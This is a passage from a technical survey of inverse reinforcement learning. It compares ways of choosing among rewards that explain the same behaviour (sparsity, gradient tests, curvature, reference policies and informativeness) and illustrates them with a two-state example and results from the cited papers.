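These results show that a short reward can reproduce the behaviour, but they don't establish that it is the expert's reward. Baimukashev and colleagues report a correlation of 0.78 between the recovered and true rewards for HalfCheetah, but they compare reward totals over whole trajectories. Shaping affects these totals mainly through the states where a trajectory starts and ends, so two very different rewards can give similar totals.

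Ranking features by their totals has a related weakness. In the two-state example, the totals of "in B" and "goes to B" over a whole trajectory differ by at most 1, because the expert is in B one step after it goes to B. We can therefore learn almost nothing about what the expert likes from which feature ranks higher.

### Sparse rewards for human readers

In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) use sparsity only to make rewards easier for people to read. They start with a reward that an algorithm has already learned and look for a sparser equivalent. This is a different aim from designing a sparse reward so that an agent learns quickly.

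Their method applies potential shaping to the learned reward and adjusts the potential by gradient descent to minimise an objective. One objective is the average absolute reward, which is the L1 norm again, and a variant uses log(1 + |r|). Another is how much the reward fluctuates from one step to the next, since a smooth reward can be easy to read even if it has few zeros. Jenner and Gleave suggest using several objectives and showing people all the results, because no single one captures everything that makes a reward understandable.

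On a 10 by 10 grid, they took a reward for reaching a goal and altered it with three kinds of shaping, one of them random. Minimising either cost function recovered a reward close to the original each time. This also worked for a reward that favoured a particular diagonal path, although that reward was not sparse.

In the two-state example, both versions of the sparsity cost would turn the true reward into (−1/3, 0, 0, 1/3) if all four steps count equally. This change does less harm here because Jenner and Gleave let the reward depend on the next state. The agent gets the reward of 1/3 for staying in B, whichever action achieves it, so the reward still applies if the actions swap effects. A reader could wrongly conclude from the zero reward for moving from A to B that the agent does not care about that move, but an agent that planned with this reward would make the right decisions.

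The method was less successful with rewards that algorithms had learned on the same grids. Rewards from preference comparisons remained noisy, and rewards from adversarial IRL differed even more from the true reward. Shaping cannot remove a real error, so Jenner and Gleave take the remaining noise as a sign that the algorithms had not learned a shaped version of the true reward. A search for the sparsest reward can therefore reveal mistakes in a learned reward, even if it cannot identify the right one.

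### When the agent may be irrational

All these methods assume that the observer knows how the expert turns its reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward and p is its planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy π exactly and wants to infer p and R from it.

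Without further assumptions, any reward R is compatible with the policy π, because a planner could ignore R and follow π anyway. Acting on the wrong reward can also lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that whatever policy a helper follows, there is some reward for which it loses at least half the maximum possible.

A natural response is to choose the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. This is much more general than counting non-zero entries. It still leads to trouble, because three degenerate pairs are almost as simple as possible:

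- a planner that always follows π, with a reward of zero
- a planner that maximises the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does
- a planner that minimises the immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π does

The proof compares program lengths. For any pair (p, R) that explains the behaviour, a few extra lines of code can apply p to R to produce π, so π cannot be much more complex than the simplest pair. Each degenerate pair can be built from π with a few more lines, so its complexity is also close to the minimum.

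Negation causes a further problem. If (p, R) explains the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite. For example, an expert who always goes to B may like B and choose well, or dislike B and always choose the worst action. The two explanations have almost the same complexity. The rewards (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, −1, −1) also have the same number of non-zero entries and the same L1 norm, so sparsity can't distinguish them either.

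Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable pair, the one people would endorse, is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that it has to specify every human bias, including how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate and why the effect is weaker for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, so choosing a reasonable pair takes information that the policy does not contain.

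Critics have also challenged this part the most. They argue that a reasonable pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour, if people have something like goals and a flawed way of pursuing them. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they have to include the policy. Critics add that the same argument would count against simplicity in physics. One could "explain" the history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a law that lists everything that happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding physical laws.

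Defenders reply that physicists mainly want to predict what happens, and an observer who knows the whole policy can already do that. They see splitting the policy into goals and mistakes as a separate step. Critics answer that physicists also split history into laws and initial conditions, to work out what would have happened otherwise. Defenders also argue that many pairs have similar complexity, so it would be a coincidence if the simplest were the right one.

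The conjecture seems weaker than the formal results, because a complicated explanation can still be the shortest one available. The point about negation doesn't depend on the conjecture, but it does depend on the programming language. Although one could invent a language in which the right pair has a very short name, maximising and minimising take about the same amount of code in ordinary languages. The two minus signs cancel in the predicted behaviour, but the sign of the reward matters when a machine acts on it. The machine would keep R or −R and discard the planner, and it would help the person or work against them depending on which it kept.

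Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which say what counts as a mistake and which rewards are plausible. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The other methods in this section make a normative assumption when they assume that the expert tends to choose the better action. This rules out the negated reward before they search for a sparse one.

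## Choosing the reward that would change the expert's policy least

Other methods prefer the reward that would change the expert's policy least if the expert went on learning from it. There is no agreed formula for this. Every reward in the feasible set makes the expert's policy optimal in the environment where the observer recorded it, so the expert would have no reason to change and all these rewards tie. The criterion separates rewards only when no candidate fits exactly, because the data are noisy or the features are wrong, or when the observed agent is still learning.

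One could measure the change by comparing the expert's policy with the policy the expert would end up with under a candidate reward. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2012) presents a method for finding a reward whose optimal policy matches the expert's behaviour. This is the most direct measure, but it requires computing the optimal policy for each candidate reward. Measuring the size of the first step a learner would take away from the expert's policy takes less computation.

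### The gradient test

Pirotta and Restelli (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, use this first step in a method called gradient IRL. Suppose that the policy has d adjustable parameters and the reward is a weighted sum of q features. Let D be the matrix with d rows and q columns whose entries give the rate at which each feature's expected discounted total changes with each parameter. The expected return is the weighted sum of those totals, so its gradient is Dw. If the expert's parameters maximise the return and could move either way, the gradient must be zero:

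Dw = 0.

Multiplying Dw = 0 by the transpose of D gives Gw = 0, where G = DᵀD. This adds no new solutions, because wᵀGw is the squared length of Dw and is zero only if Dw is. After fitting a policy to recorded trajectories, the observer can estimate D from the same trajectories without modelling the environment or solving for any optimal policy.

A variant of the two-state example shows what the test asks for. Suppose the expert cannot see which state it is in, so it has to go to B with the same probability p from both. It does not value randomness, and it is equally likely to start in either state. On the first step it is in B half the time and switches state half the time. The discount factors of all later steps add up to 1, and on each of them it is in B with probability p and switches with probability 2p(1 − p). The totals are therefore

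"in B": 0.5 + p  
"switches state": 0.5 + 2p(1 − p).

Suppose the observer sees p = 0.622, as before. As p rises, the first total increases at a rate of 1 and the second changes at a rate of 2 − 4p = −0.49. So D = (1, −0.49), and the test requires w₁ = 0.49w₂. An expert who values a step in B about half as much as a switch would choose this p, because the extra time in B from a higher p would just make up for the lost switches. In general, Pirotta and Restelli interpret the weights as exchange rates of this kind, at a policy where no small change improves every total at once.

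Zero weights also satisfy Gw = 0, and so does any multiple of a solution. Pirotta and Restelli therefore require the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, which gives (0.33, 0.67) here. This constraint excludes an expert who dislikes one of the features, although they say it loses no generality.

### No solution, one solution or many

The number of solutions depends on the null space of G, and so on how the number of features compares with the freedom in the policy. The same observed probability, 0.622, can produce all three cases:

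| Expert | Features | Dimension of null space | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see its state | "in B", "switches state" | 1 | (0.33, 0.67) |
| Cannot see its state | "in A", "in B", "switches state" | 2 | Any point between (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.33, 0.67) |
| Sees its state | "in B", "switches state" | 0 | (0.74, 0.26), with a gradient that is not zero |

In the second row, there is one equation for three weights, and its solutions include a constant reward. Pirotta and Restelli advise removing constant and duplicate features first. If there are still more features than policy parameters, they say another criterion, such as sparsity, may be necessary.

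In the third row the policy has two parameters, one probability for each state, so there are two equations:

0.44w₁ + 0.77w₂ = 0  
0.56w₁ − 1.26w₂ = 0

Only zero weights solve both, because an agent who doesn't value randomness mixes two actions only if they are equally good, and no other weights on these features make them equally good in both states. Gradient IRL then returns the weights with the shortest gradient. Pirotta and Restelli describe the resulting reward as the one that "induces the minimum change in the policy parameters".

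This minimum can be misleading. An agent with weights (0.74, 0.26) does best by switching on every step, so it never stays in B, whereas the expert stays there 62 per cent of the time. Yet the gradient at the expert's policy points towards staying in B more often. Pirotta and Restelli warn that when the gradient is not small, the optimal policy for the chosen reward can be arbitrarily different from the expert's, and that what counts as small depends on the problem.

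The length of a non-zero gradient also depends on how the researcher parameterises the policy. Measuring a steering angle in degrees instead of radians changes some entries of D and can change which weights give the shortest gradient, but it doesn't change the exact solutions of Dw = 0.

### When noise removes the solution

Even if the right weights make the true gradient zero, errors in estimating D usually make it full rank, and then only zero weights solve the equations. Pirotta and Restelli bound the damage. Let ε be the largest error in any feature's estimated gradient, and let ρ be the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the convex hull of these gradients, in the plane they span. If ε is below ρ, the distance between the true and estimated weights is at most

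√(2(1 − √(1 − (ε/ρ)²))).

This is about 0.10 when ε/ρ is 0.1 and 0.52 when it is 0.5. Small errors therefore don't guarantee accurate weights. If the gradients lie almost along one line, ρ is small too.

Pirotta and Restelli tested the method on linear-quadratic control, in which an agent steers a system towards a target and is penalised quadratically for distance and effort. In two dimensions, the simplest gradient estimator gave larger errors with 1,000 trajectories than a lower-variance estimator gave with 10. They also tested it on the mountain car task, in which an underpowered car has to drive back and forth to get out of a valley. The method performed better than the alternatives when demonstrations were very scarce but ranked in the middle when there were more. The reward it recovered favoured approaching the goal slowly.

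Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020), in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, take the noise into account. Their method, Σ-GIRL, adjusts the entries of D until some weights solve the equations, with more freedom to change the uncertain entries. It picks the weights that require the least implausible adjustment. This amounts to dividing the squared gradient by its estimated variance, so a large gradient counts for little if it could easily be noise. Doubling the weights doubles both the gradient and its standard error, so this objective, unlike the plain one, does not favour small weights.

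If the true null space has dimension one, the expected error in the weights is at most proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of trajectories. On a continuous grid task, 30 trajectories were enough to recover the expert's weights almost exactly. In another test, two experts had the same reward but took different routes around some puddles, one going up first and the other down. Ramponi and colleagues could not recover the right weights from the first expert alone, but could after pooling data from both. Different optimal policies add different equations for the same weights, so they can shrink a null space that more data from one expert would leave unchanged.

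### Experts who value randomness and experts who never randomise

The return in gradient IRL has no entropy bonus, so random choices can pass the test only as a tie or a compromise. In the original two-state example, the expert sees its state, likes B and values randomness. If the features are "in A" and "in B", its choices pass the test only under a constant reward. The true reward fails because going to B more often would increase the return.

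For an entropy-regularised expert, one should add the gradient of the bonus. With a common probability p, the discounted bonus at temperature 1 is twice the entropy of a single choice, and its slope at p = 0.622 is −1. The condition becomes

w_B − w_A − 1 = 0,

which recovers the true reward up to a constant. Zero weights no longer pass, and the known temperature fixes the scale.

The test has a different problem when the expert always goes to B. Here p is already 1 and cannot rise, so the expert can be optimal even though the slope of its return is positive. If the researcher describes the policy by its log-odds instead, the slope shrinks to zero as p approaches 1 whatever the reward, so every reward passes. Pirotta and Restelli make deterministic policies random before applying the test, for example by adding Gaussian noise to continuous actions.

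### Why shaping always passes

Potential shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the gradient. If a reward passes the test, so does every shaped version of it.

The feature "in B" minus half of the feature "goes to B" is a shaping term, as we found using the rank condition. For the expert that cannot see its state, these features total 0.5 + p and 2p, so the combination totals 0.5 whatever p is. Its slope is therefore zero at every policy, and watching an expert with a different p would not help either. The second derivative is also zero, so the next method, which uses curvature, cannot distinguish between shaped versions of a reward.

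### Maxima, minima and saddle points

The gradient of the return with respect to the policy's parameters is zero at a maximum, but also at a minimum or a saddle point, where some changes to the policy would raise the return and others would lower it. *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (2023) therefore presents a zero gradient as a necessary condition for optimality.

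Requiring non-negative weights does not solve this. Suppose that, for the expert that cannot see its state, the observer chooses the features "in A" and "stays put" instead of "in B" and "switches state". The slopes are now −1 and 0.49, and the weights are again (0.33, 0.67). But an agent with this reward likes being in A and staying put, so p = 0.622 is the worst policy it could choose, earning 0.98, whereas always going to A would earn 1.5. The gradient is exactly zero, but the inferred preferences are the reverse of those that would explain the behaviour.

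The second derivative distinguishes the two rewards. It is −2.7 for the reward on B and switching, so the return falls whichever way p moves, and +2.7 for the reward on A and staying, so the return rises. With several parameters, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian. If the Hessian is negative definite at a stationary point, the return curves downwards in every direction and the point is a strict local maximum.

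Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), use curvature both to exclude minima and saddle points and to choose among the remaining rewards. They prefer the reward that penalises departures from the expert's policy most, much as margin methods prefer a wide gap between the best and next-best actions. Their algorithm also constructs its own features:

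1. Fit a policy to the demonstrations and estimate how often the expert visits each state.
2. Find all the Q-functions for which the policy gradient is zero. They form the null space of a matrix built from the fitted policy and the visits.
3. In each state, subtract the policy's average Q-value, which leaves each action's advantage over the average. Use these advantages as reward features.
4. Estimate the Hessian for each feature. Drop features whose return curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, and reverse the sign of those that only curve upwards.
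5. Weight the remaining features in proportion to their total downward curvature, which is the trace of the Hessian with its sign reversed.

For the expert who cannot see its state, the second step allows three independent Q-functions, and the third reduces them to one reward, about

(−0.67, 0.41, 0.53, −0.32).

This reward is positive for switching and negative for staying. Up to shaping and scale, it is equivalent to a reward of 0.49 for each step in B and 1 for each switch, so the method has found the right motive without a list of features.

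The third step also resolves the shaping ambiguity, because among rewards that differ only by shaping, exactly one averages zero under the policy in every state. Metelli and colleagues choose this version because it needs no model of the environment, and they expect advantages to transfer better than Q-values. But the rewards still depend on action labels, so if the two actions swapped effects, the reward above would favour staying put.

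The method works only if the policy has fewer parameters than it could have. If the two-state expert has a separate probability for each state, the only Q-functions that meet the method's condition give both actions the same value. Subtracting the averages then leaves a reward of zero, so there is no curvature to maximise.

The trace is also a compromise. Metelli and colleagues first consider making the flattest direction as sharply curved as possible, but this takes a lot of computation. Using the trace instead can select a reward with curvatures of −10 and 0 over one with −3 and −3, even though the first would let the expert's policy change in one direction with almost no loss of expected return. Dropping features one at a time can also discard a good combination. Two features with curvatures of (−3, 1) and (1, −3) each give a saddle point, but their sum has curvatures of (−2, −2) and gives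 a maximum.

Metelli and colleagues mostly measured how quickly a new agent learned from the recovered reward. In a taxi task with 100 demonstrations, the agent learned faster from the recovered reward than from the true one, both when the expert made no random moves and when it made them 10 per cent of the time. In a one-dimensional control task with 20 demonstrations, the agent's policy came closer to the expert's, and did so faster, with the recovered reward than with the true reward or gradient IRL. In a task of driving a car up a hill, with 20 demonstrations from a driver who acted at random 10 per cent of the time, the agent again learned faster from the recovered reward than from the true one.

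Learning faster with the recovered reward than with the true reward is useful, but it is not evidence that the recovered reward is what the expert wanted. Learning can be faster because a reward made of advantages shows immediately whether an action was better than average, whereas the true reward may arrive many steps later.

### Agents that are still learning

If the agent has not finished learning, the observer can compare its actual changes of policy with those that a reward predicts. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that each update follows the gradient:

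change in parameters = α × Dw,

where α is the learning rate. They choose the weights whose predicted updates have the smallest total squared distance from the observed ones.

If a learner's learning rates are known, a D of full column rank makes the weights unique, including their scale, whereas for an expert at its optimum it leaves only zero weights. Suppose a learner who cannot see its state likes B and starts with p = 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, its first update raises the log-odds of going to B from 0 to 0.25. For the features "in A" and "in B", the predicted update is 0.25(w_B − w_A), so the observer infers that w_B − w_A = 1.

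The constant and any other shaping term remain unknown because they don't affect the updates. When the solution isn't unique, the paper suggests adding a penalty on squared weights. In this example, a very small penalty gives (−0.5, 0.5), a learner that dislikes A as much as it likes B. If the learning rates are also unknown, doubling them all and halving the weights gives the same predicted updates, so the scale of the weights is again unknown.

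Watching a learner also reveals something about situations that an expert avoids. A novice driver gets into such situations, and the observer can see how the driver's behaviour then changes. But this approach requires a stronger assumption about how the agent learns. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli point to some evidence that people learn in a similar way to gradient methods, but a person who improves by copying a friend would mislead the observer.

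### The recovery matrix in optimal control

Control engineers use a similar test on a single trajectory, without fitting a policy. *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018) constructs a "recovery matrix" from part of a trajectory. The feature weights lie in the null space of this matrix.

Consider a cart on a line that halves its distance from the origin at every step. At each step it pays w₁ times its squared position and w₂ times the square of its latest move. An observer sees it move by −4 to position 4 and then by −2 to position 2. If x_k is the position that move u_k leads to, minimising the cost subject to the law of motion gives

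2w₁x_k − λ_k + λ_{k+1} = 0  
2w₂u_k + λ_k = 0.

The multipliers λ, called costates, measure how a small change of position would affect the costs from that step onwards. Eliminating all but the last of them leaves one equation for each observed move:

12w₁ − 8w₂ + λ = 0  
4w₁ − 4w₂ + λ = 0

The coefficients form the recovery matrix. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives w₂ = 2w₁, so the cart's cost puts twice as much weight on squared effort as on squared distance. The remaining λ stands for everything that happens after the recording ends, so part of a trajectory can be enough to recover the weights.

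Jin and colleagues' condition for recovering the weights up to scale is a rank of r + n − 1, where r is the number of features and n is the number of state variables. Here the required rank is 2, which takes two moves to reach. A cart resting at the origin would provide no information about the weights, however long the recording. If the feature list includes irrelevant features as well as the right ones, and the rank is high enough, the irrelevant ones get a weight of zero.

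This method has the same weaknesses as the gradient test. The kernel contains the negative of every solution, so we cannot tell from the equations alone whether the cart minimises the cost or maximises it. A third feature measuring the change in squared position would be an undiscounted shaping term. The unknown λ can absorb its effect, so the rank stays at 2 when it should be 3, and recording more moves helps only if the recording reaches the end of the task.

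Real trajectories rarely satisfy such equations exactly. Molloy, Ford and Perez (2020), in *Online Inverse Optimal Control for Control-Constrained Discrete-Time Systems*, choose the weights that minimise the sum of the squared violations, just as gradient IRL minimises the gradient. They rule out zero weights by fixing the first weight at a positive number, which assumes that the first feature matters. Their method processes the observations one at a time without storing them. It also skips the equation for the control whenever the control is at its limit, such as a motor at full power, because the gradient need not be zero there, as with the expert who always goes to B.

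### Staying close to a reference policy

A third reading of "least change" compares the expert with some reference policy, such as a habit or what the system would do if left alone. Suppose that an agent maximises its reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its choices from a reference policy π₀. The probability of each action is then proportional to π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ), and the same steps as for the entropy bonus give the feasible set:

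r(s, a) = λ log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)], for any function v of the state.

If π₀ chooses every action equally often, this set is the same as the earlier one, up to a constant. Other reference policies shift the set but don't make it smaller, because they put no new constraints on v.

The choice of reference policy can also reverse the conclusion. In the two-state example, suppose that the temperature is 1, the reward depends only on the state, and the expert goes to B 62.2 per cent of the time. If the reference policy goes to B half the time, the expert values B at 1 more than A. If the reference policy also goes to B 62.2 per cent of the time, the expert is indifferent. If it goes to B 73.1 per cent of the time, the expert values A at 1 more than B and has only partly overcome the reference policy's tendency to go to B.

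Relative-entropy IRL, which Boularias, Kober and Peters introduced in 2011, applies this idea to whole trajectories. It searches for the trajectory distribution closest to a reference distribution among those that match the expert's feature totals to within a tolerance. Like maximum entropy IRL, it therefore selects a pattern of behaviour and does not distinguish between sets of weights that predict the same pattern. Pirotta and Restelli point out that it avoids solving for optimal policies but needs trajectories from a non-expert policy that explores. When Ramponi and colleagues tested Σ-GIRL on a control task, they gave relative-entropy IRL this additional data, but it still recovered the weights less accurately than Σ-GIRL did.

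In linearly solvable control, which Dvijotham and Todorov used for inverse optimal control in 2010, the reference can come from physics. The agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly and is penalised for their divergence from the passive dynamics, which describe what would happen without control, such as a pendulum swinging freely. The ratio of observed to passive probabilities gives the differences in value between possible next states, and the reward for each state can be computed from these values without searching for optimal policies.

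In the two-state example with passive dynamics of 50 per cent, this gives the true reward up to a constant. The answer is unique because the reward is allowed to depend only on the state, which rules out the explanation that the agent enjoys the walk. An observer can measure the passive dynamics of a pendulum by switching off the motor, but has no equally simple way to find out what a person would do without preferences.

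## Choosing the shaped reward that carries most information

Potential shaping doesn't change the best policy, but it can change how long an agent takes to learn it. In the two-state example, the true reward (0, 0, 1, 1) gives the same reward for both actions in each state. A learner in A that tries each action once gets zero both times. It has to learn that B is worth reaching before it can tell that "go to B" is the better action. Under (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5), a shaped version of the same reward, the rewards for the two actions differ by 0.5 the first time the learner tries them.

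The delay grows in longer tasks. Suppose a corridor has ten cells and a reward only at the far end. The learner uses Q-learning, which updates its estimate for each action from the reward it just received and its current estimate for the next cell. If all estimates start at zero, the first run along the corridor changes only the estimate for the last cell, and the second run reaches the cell before it. The estimate for the first cell stays at zero until the tenth run.

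One could therefore choose the shaped version of a reward that is easiest to learn from. Researchers who design rewards call this property informativeness.

### Gaps over short horizons

Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), turned informativeness into a score that a computer can maximise. Take a target policy π, which the learner should end up with. Let Q_h(s, a) be the discounted reward that an agent expects from the present step and the next h steps if it takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. The gap at horizon h is

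δ_h(s, a) = Q_h(s, π(s)) − Q_h(s, a).

At horizon 0 this is just the difference between two immediate rewards. With no limit on the horizon, it is the full cost of the mistake. Write δ*(s, a) for that full cost under the original reward. The informativeness of a reward R is then

I(R) = −Σ_h Σ_s Σ_a max(0, δ*(s, a) − δ_h(s, a)),

where the sums run over a chosen list of horizons, all states, and all actions that are not optimal. Each term is the part of a mistake's cost that is still invisible after h steps. The highest possible score is zero.

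Devidze and colleagues prove that shaping with the optimal value function as the potential achieves this maximum at every horizon. Each optimal action then has a reward of zero, and every other action has an immediate negative reward equal in size to the total return lost by taking it. For an agent that always goes to B in the two-state example, the optimal values are 1 in A and 2 in B, and the shaped reward is (−0.5, 0, −0.5, 0).

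With that agent's policy as the target, these are the scores at horizon 0 for some rewards from the plane:

| Reward | Immediate gap in each state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1), the true reward | 0 | −1 |
| (−1/3, 0, 0, 1/3), the smallest L1 norm | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| (−0.5, 0, −0.5, 0), shaped with the optimal values | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 2, 0, 1), prefers being in A | 1 | 0 |

At every longer horizon, all the rewards in the plane tie, because after two steps the agent is in B whichever action it took first. Devidze and colleagues used horizons of 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 in their experiments. By their definition, horizon 1 already covers two steps of reward, so none of those horizons would distinguish between these four rewards.

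Even at horizon 0, several rewards can tie for the highest score. Increasing the gap beyond the full cost doesn't raise the score, so the reward of an agent who would rather be in A is among those tied. The group also tested a score that rises with every increase in the gap, but the reward it selects depends on the largest reward the researcher allows. If that limit is 1, the most informative reward in the plane is (0, 1, −1, 0). If it is 2, the most informative is (1/3, 2, −2, −1/3), which penalises the agent for staying in B. Margin methods depend on an arbitrary bound in the same way.

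### The log-policy reward

For a randomising expert, the counterpart of shaping with the optimal values is the reward log π(a|s). In the example, this is about (−0.974, −0.474, −0.974, −0.474), which is (−0.5, 0, −0.5, 0) with about 0.474 subtracted from each entry.

Under this reward every state has a value of zero. The expert's expected reward on each step is −0.663, the average of the two logarithms weighted by how often it takes each action. Its entropy bonus is 0.663, so the two cancel on every step. Shaping has moved all future value into the immediate reward, so the agent can choose actions without considering later steps.

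The drawback is that this reward explains almost nothing. An observer who uses it to explain why the expert goes to B can say only that the expert likes choosing "go to B", by the amount that its choices imply. This reward also takes as many numbers to state as the policy does, whereas the true reward in the example contains a single fact, that being in B is better than being in A by 1.

Informativeness is unrelated to the entropy in maximum entropy IRL. All rewards in the plane predict the same behaviour, so their entropy is the same, 0.663 per choice, even when their informativeness differs. A more informative reward also doesn't contain more information about the expert, because switching to it from another candidate rules out no rewards, whereas a new demonstration can rule out some.

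### Explicable reward design

A reward that indicates the right action in every state is also hard for a person to read or check. Devidze and colleagues wanted rewards that people could understand, for example in educational games where the learner is human. They call a reward explicable if it is informative and sparse. They measure sparsity by counting the states in which any action has a non-zero reward. Their approach therefore limits where rewards appear, whereas Jenner and Gleave use shaping to simplify a finished reward.

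The designer in this method is a teacher who already knows the original reward and its optimal policies. The original reward is non-zero only in certain goal states. The method then works as follows:

1. Require the new reward to keep the target policy optimal. In each state, the full gap between the target action and any wrong action must be at least as large as the smallest such gap under the original reward. This also prevents any wrong action from becoming optimal.
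2. Allow non-zero rewards only in the goal states and in at most B other states, and limit the size of every reward.
3. For a given set of allowed states, find the reward with the highest informativeness. The gaps are linear in the reward and the score is concave, so standard software can find the global optimum.
4. Choose the states greedily. Start with the goal states alone, try adding each other state in turn, keep the one that raises the score most, and repeat until the budget B runs out.

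On a grid with 48 cells besides the goal and a budget of five, the greedy search solves 230 optimisation problems, whereas trying every set of five would take about 1.7 million. Under certain assumptions about the curvature of a slightly modified score, the greedy choice achieves at least a fraction 1 − e^(−c) of the best possible improvement, where c depends on that curvature. A teacher who already believes certain states matter can add a bonus for choosing them.

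In the two-state example, B is the goal state. With a budget of zero, the teacher can't put rewards in A, so a learner there still sees no immediate difference. In B the teacher can do better. For instance, (0, 0, 0.5, 1) raises the score at horizon 0 from −1 to −0.5.

This reward keeps "always go to B" optimal, but it is not a shaped version of the true reward. Under this reward, a randomising agent with temperature 1 would go to B with probability 0.60 from A and 0.71 from B, instead of 0.622 from both. The constraints in step 1 are weaker than shaping and suit an exactly optimal expert. If the expert randomises, the observer would have to require instead that the reward stay in the plane.

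### Learning speed in four rooms

Devidze and colleagues tested the method on a 7 by 7 grid divided into four rooms. The agent gets a reward of 10 for moving right from the goal cell in the top right corner, and no other reward. On each step there is a 10 per cent chance that a different action replaces the one it chose. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gives the number of episodes that a Q-learning agent needed to reach 25 and 95 per cent of the expected reward, averaged over 40 runs:

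| Reward used for training | States with rewards | Informativeness | Episodes to 25% | Episodes to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −0.156 | 1,688 | 20,570 |
| Shaped with the optimal values | 49 | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Hand-made, five subgoals | 6 | −0.112 | 1,010 | Never |
| Shaped with values from the hand-made reward | 49 | −0.080 | 35 | 146 |
| Designed, the same five subgoals | 6 | −0.107 | 49 | 14,252 |
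| Designed, three states chosen greedily | 4 | −0.084 | 177 | 1,514 |
| Designed, five states chosen greedily | 6 | −0.071 | 37 | 822 |
| Designed, all states allowed | 49 | 0 | 9 | 90 |

Rewarding five extra states made learning 25 times faster by the 95 per cent measure. The greedy search was given no information about which cells mattered, yet it picked doorways between the rooms. The hand-made reward gave +1 for the right action and −1 for the others at five subgoals. It was more informative than the original reward by this score, but it violated the invariance condition, and the agent learned a worse policy.

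The score predicts learning speed only roughly. The reward shaped with values from the hand-made one is less informative than the best five-state reward, but the agent reached 95 per cent in 146 episodes with it, compared with 822 for the five-state reward. Two rewards with a perfect score took 15 and 90 episodes. The fastest reward requires the optimal values, so the teacher must have solved the task before the learner starts.

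A second task had too many states for the method to handle directly. The agent moves along a line and has to pick up a key near one end before reaching a goal near the other. The teacher divided the line into 20 segments, designed rewards for this simplified version, and tested them on an agent in the original task. The agent failed to learn from the original reward but succeeded with the designed ones. One of these, with five extra rewarded states, gave a large reward for picking up the key.

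### Adapting to the learner

The 2021 score depends on the target policy but not on the learner's current behaviour. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the teacher redesign the reward as the learner improves. They first define a reward's informativeness as how well the learner would do after one update with it. Evaluating this for every candidate would take a lot of computation, so they derive its gradient for a simple learner and keep the part that depends on the reward.

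In the version they use in practice, each state contributes

Σ_a π_L(a|s)² · (A(s, a) − Ā(s)) · (R(s, a) − R̄(s)).

Here π_L is the learner's current policy, and A(s, a) is the advantage of an action under the original reward when the agent follows the target policy afterwards. The bars denote averages over the learner's choice of action. The sum is large when the reward is higher for the actions that the teacher knows are better. The full score multiplies each state's contribution by how often the learner visits that state and by how often the target policy does.

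Suppose the two-state learner goes to B with probability p, and the immediate rewards for its two actions differ by g. Each state then contributes gp²(1 − p)² to the score. Under the true reward g is zero, so the score is zero at every stage of learning. Under the log-policy reward g is 0.5, and each state contributes 0.031 for a learner who chooses at random and 0.004 for one who already goes to B 90 per cent of the time. The contribution is also 0.004 for a learner who goes to A 90 per cent of the time. A teacher using this score therefore focuses on states where the learner is undecided, not those where it is confidently wrong, because this kind of learner changes its policy slowly wherever one action dominates.

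The score also grows in proportion to g, so something else must again limit the reward. Devidze and colleagues prove a convergence result for a learner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In this result, the teacher's only constraint is a bound, R_max, on the size of the reward, and the best reward for each action is either R_max or −R_max. In the worst case, the learner discards one bad action per round, so the number of rounds it needs grows in proportion to the number of actions.

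Their experiments used versions of the same two tasks and a policy-gradient learner. To keep the rewards readable, the teacher had to give all cells in a region the same reward for a given action, which left 40 numbers to choose in the four rooms and 15 in the key task. The baselines were the original reward, a reward that met the invariance constraints without maximising informativeness, and the 2021 method. The learner improved fastest with the adaptive rewards on both tasks. The advantage was larger across a group of learners with different bad habits, such as often taking the wrong action at doorways, because a single fixed reward cannot suit them all.

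An adaptive reward is even less likely to describe the expert, because two learners imitating the same expert would get different rewards, and each learner's reward would change during training. Devidze and colleagues also acknowledge that such changes could make learning unstable.

### Putting the dynamics into the shaping term

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, apply a related idea to inference itself. They start from adversarial IRL, in which the classifier's score includes a shaping term. In the standard version, this term uses the state that the agent happened to reach. Zhan and colleagues instead train a model of the environment and average over the states that the agent could have reached:

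f(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[φ(s′)] − φ(s).

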